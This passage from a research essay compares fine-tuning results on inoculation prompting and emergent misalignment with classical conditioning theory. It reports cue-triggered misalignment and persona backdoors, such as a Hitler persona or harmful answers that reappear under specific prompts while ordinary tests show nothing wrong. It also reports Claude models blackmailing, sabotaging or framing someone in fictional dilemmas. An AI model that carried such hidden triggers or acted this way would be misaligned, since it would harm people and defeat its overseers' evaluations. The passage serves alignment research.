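One of their experiments resembles Kamin's first phase. They first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish, with one of these sentences before each example. "You are Bob" now reduced how much Spanish the model learned about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did, although it had not done so before the first stage. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the reason remains unclear.

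Blocking also requires that the first cue predict the right outcome. In the insecure-code experiment, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention them did not reduce it.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea as a score for each training response:

score = log P(response with the instruction) − log P(response with a neutral prompt)

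Both probabilities come from the original model. The higher the score, the less of the training reward is left to be explained by fine-tuning. This remainder is analogous to the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, although that rule does not use logarithms.

### Other explanations for inoculation

An instruction might also work without predicting the trait. If the same sentence precedes every training example, it may gain some control over the model's behavior just by being present, and removing the sentence would remove that control. This is closer to overshadowing than to blocking. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this effect conditionalization and tests it with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus.

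Irrelevant sentences suppressed at least some traits in five of Riché and Warncke's seven sets of experiments. With Spanish and capitals, however, these sentences made the traits generalize better. Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed instruction with many rephrasings, so that no single wording accompanied the trait. This usually restored the traits they wanted to keep, but often restored the unwanted ones too. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the effect, and that inoculation explains most of it when inoculation works well. Each of their data points came from a single training run, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

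The two explanations make different predictions about traits the instruction doesn't mention. Blocking should affect only the trait the instruction predicts, whereas overshadowing by a fixed sentence should weaken every trait in the examples. Riché and Warncke often found that a fixed instruction weakened both wanted and unwanted traits, which suggests that both processes occurred.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that inoculation does more than tie a trait to the inoculation prompt. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that elicited the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test. If training had only tied the trait to the prompt, restoring the prompt should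 have brought the trait back in full.

A researcher commenting on the forum post *Inoculation prompting* offers another explanation, in which the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples show, so fitting them does not require strengthening the model's bad persona. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this gap would be a negative prediction error, which could push the tendency to misbehave below its starting level. An experimenter could look for such a drop in a model that sometimes misbehaves before fine-tuning. If the instruction only removes the prediction error, the tendency should stay about where it was.

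### Cues that bring the behavior back

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether several remedies for emergent misalignment remove the misalignment or only make it depend on a cue. Their comparison of prompts with and without a cue is a test of stimulus control, though they don't use ideas from conditioning.

| Training | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful recipes for fish, mixed with harmless recipes for other food | A question about a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
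| Insecure code (90%) mixed with harmless chat | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | The same request | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The percentages are the share of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned. In the first row, 20% of the recipes were harmful, and the question was the most effective of the three sea-related ones with separately reported figures. Harmless chat that came after the insecure code greatly reduced the effect of the coding cue but did not remove it. Someone who tested only ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these models.

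Inoculation could leave a model with a stronger cue for the unwanted trait. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the answer format from training. The researchers then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. If inoculation works like blocking, a good inoculation prompt should also be a strong trigger, because it keeps control of the trait. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment were also the strongest triggers.

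The triggers were hard to guess. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back, although it means the opposite of the training instruction. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in their random seeds ranged from never claiming to be Hitler to doing so 90% of the time.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for an invented word that marked unsafe behavior in training. Negating the sentence that contained the word, or replacing the word with English synonyms, often still produced misaligned behavior. The strength of this effect again varied widely between training runs.

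These prompts may still lie on a generalization gradient if distance is measured by the model's internal activity. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's activity just before it answered each test prompt with its average activity during inoculated training. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often a prompt brought back misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. For capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24.

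Ramanauskas and Şimşek had already shown with their agents that a cue needs to be described as the learner receives it. But Kwon and colleagues measured the activity after fine-tuning, so their result helps find triggers in a finished model but doesn't predict which triggers a model will acquire.

### Clean examples that strengthen a trigger

Harmless examples can also strengthen a cue. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that could teach a trait and all shared a trigger, such as a particular name in the prompt. Alone, these examples taught the trait weakly or not at all. When the researchers added clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the trait, the model began to show the trait whenever the trigger appeared.

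| Learner | Trait | Rate with the trigger, no clean examples | Rate with the trigger, clean examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Small image classifier | Labels other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Without the trigger, the rates stayed low. Extra training alone doesn't explain the change, because the clean examples had to resemble the ones that carried the trait. General instruction data had no effect in the first experiment, and adding the same number of correctly labeled digits of other kinds lowered the classifier's rate to 6.2%.

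Clarke and colleagues themselves make the comparison with conditioning, citing Rescorla and Wagner's prediction that presenting one cue of a pair without the outcome weakens it and lets the other gain strength. Suppose the task is nine times as salient as the trigger. Training on the two together gives the task a strength of 0.9 and the trigger 0.1. In a conversation about something else, the trigger appears without the task, so the model shows little of the trait. Once training also includes the task without the trait, the task's strength moves toward 0 and the trigger's toward 1. Similarly, the tone gained control over Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons when the lit key also appeared without food.

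This explains why harmless data had a different effect in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Models trained only on insecure code misbehaved in ordinary conversation, probably because the controlling feature was also present there, such as the assistant's general character. Adding harmless chat took control away from that feature. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the task was the dominant feature and was absent from the test conversations, so training on the trait alone had little visible effect.

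The comparison has limits. Clarke and colleagues found that a minimum number of examples with the trait was necessary, however many clean examples they added. The Rescorla-Wagner rule produces no such minimum if training continues long enough. Clarke and colleagues explain their result with a regression model that does produce one, because it includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

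The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Under plain gradient descent, which matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule, one trait didn't appear and another appeared whether or not the trigger was present. Plain gradient descent may have been too slow to strengthen a weak cue, but the experiments don't establish this.

### What makes a lesson narrow or broad

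Clarke and colleagues built their 19th-century experiment on one that Betley and others had published in 2025. Betley's group fine-tuned models to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book. A narrow rule about birds would have fit these examples, but GPT-4.1 adopted a broad 19th-century persona. Open-weight models showed a much weaker effect. How broadly a model generalized therefore depended on the model as well as on the examples.

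When Betley's group trained GPT-4.1 only on the answers that matched Hitler's biography, the model adopted his persona even without the special answer format. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data limited the persona to responses in that format.

Contrasts of this kind make a learner generalize more narrowly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to make training generalize more broadly. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Further training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

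The researchers got an equally large improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail but still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later Claude models did.

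Kutasov and colleagues don't discuss conditioning, but it suggests one reason for the difference. If every example of good behavior contains the same kind of dilemma, details of that dilemma can gain control of the behavior. The advice conversations lack those details, so the model cannot depend on them.

The quality of the answers also mattered. The researchers had Claude rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. Using training examples that differed from the test was therefore not enough, and the answers also had to show the broader principle clearly.

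How far a trained behavior spreads can also depend on which layers are updated during fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on harmful advice in one subject and tested them on others. The unsafe behavior generally spread less when they updated only the last three layers than when they updated the first three, even when the models had learned it equally well in the original subject. The choice of layers made little difference to how far excessive flattery spread.

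### Measuring salience before fine-tuning

A prompt's salience to a language model depends on what the model has already learned, so a forecaster has to measure it in the model itself before fine-tuning. The wording alone does not reveal it, since "You are Bob" became an effective inoculation prompt without being reworded. By contrast, an experimenter can measure the loudness of a noise without testing a rat. People also bring prior beliefs to an experiment, but they can answer questions about them before training begins.

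Researchers can measure how strongly an inoculation prompt elicits the unwanted trait from the original model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports such measurements and cites Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts that elicit a trait more strongly also tend to inoculate against it better. Riché and Warncke found that elicitation strength predicts inoculation well but not completely, as one would expect if irrelevant sentences can also suppress traits.

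Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, come closest to measuring a context's salience in advance. They fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviors and 15 training prompts. The behaviors included mentioning goblins and agreeing with a user's wrong solution. For each model, they calculated:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

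Before fine-tuning, they had also measured how much the model's internal activity under each training prompt differed from its activity under the default prompt. The more distinctive the prompt was by this measure, the more narrowly the behavior generalized. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to roughly half and a third of the variation in narrowness, respectively.

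Zhao and colleagues write that the default persona "overshadows" others, but they use the word in its everyday sense. In conditioning terms, a distinctive prompt would be a salient cue that takes control from the features all prompts share.

They also changed the distance deliberately, by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would under the default prompt. They then taught it a new behavior under the playful prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for agreeing with wrong solutions, and from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. But distance may not be the only cause. In one comparison, extra training that barely changed the distance reduced narrowness for agreeing with wrong solutions and increased it for writing code that passed only the visible tests.

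Designers might also use earlier training to make the intended feature more salient. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews attempts to do this by training models on specially written documents before fine-tuning. Some attempts changed what the models later generalized, but the effects could be weak, disappear with further training, or depend on cues in the prompt.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rate of harmful advice in the subject a model was trained on predicted the rate in another subject, and that for each pair of subjects this relationship was much the same across models. A forecaster can use it to estimate how far a behavior has spread without measuring salience, but only after fine-tuning the model and measuring the behavior in one subject.

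*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets a harder task. A language model reads descriptions of a dataset and a target model, then estimates the probability that fine-tuning on the dataset will make the target model misaligned. The outcome counts as misalignment only if the change exceeds what harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.
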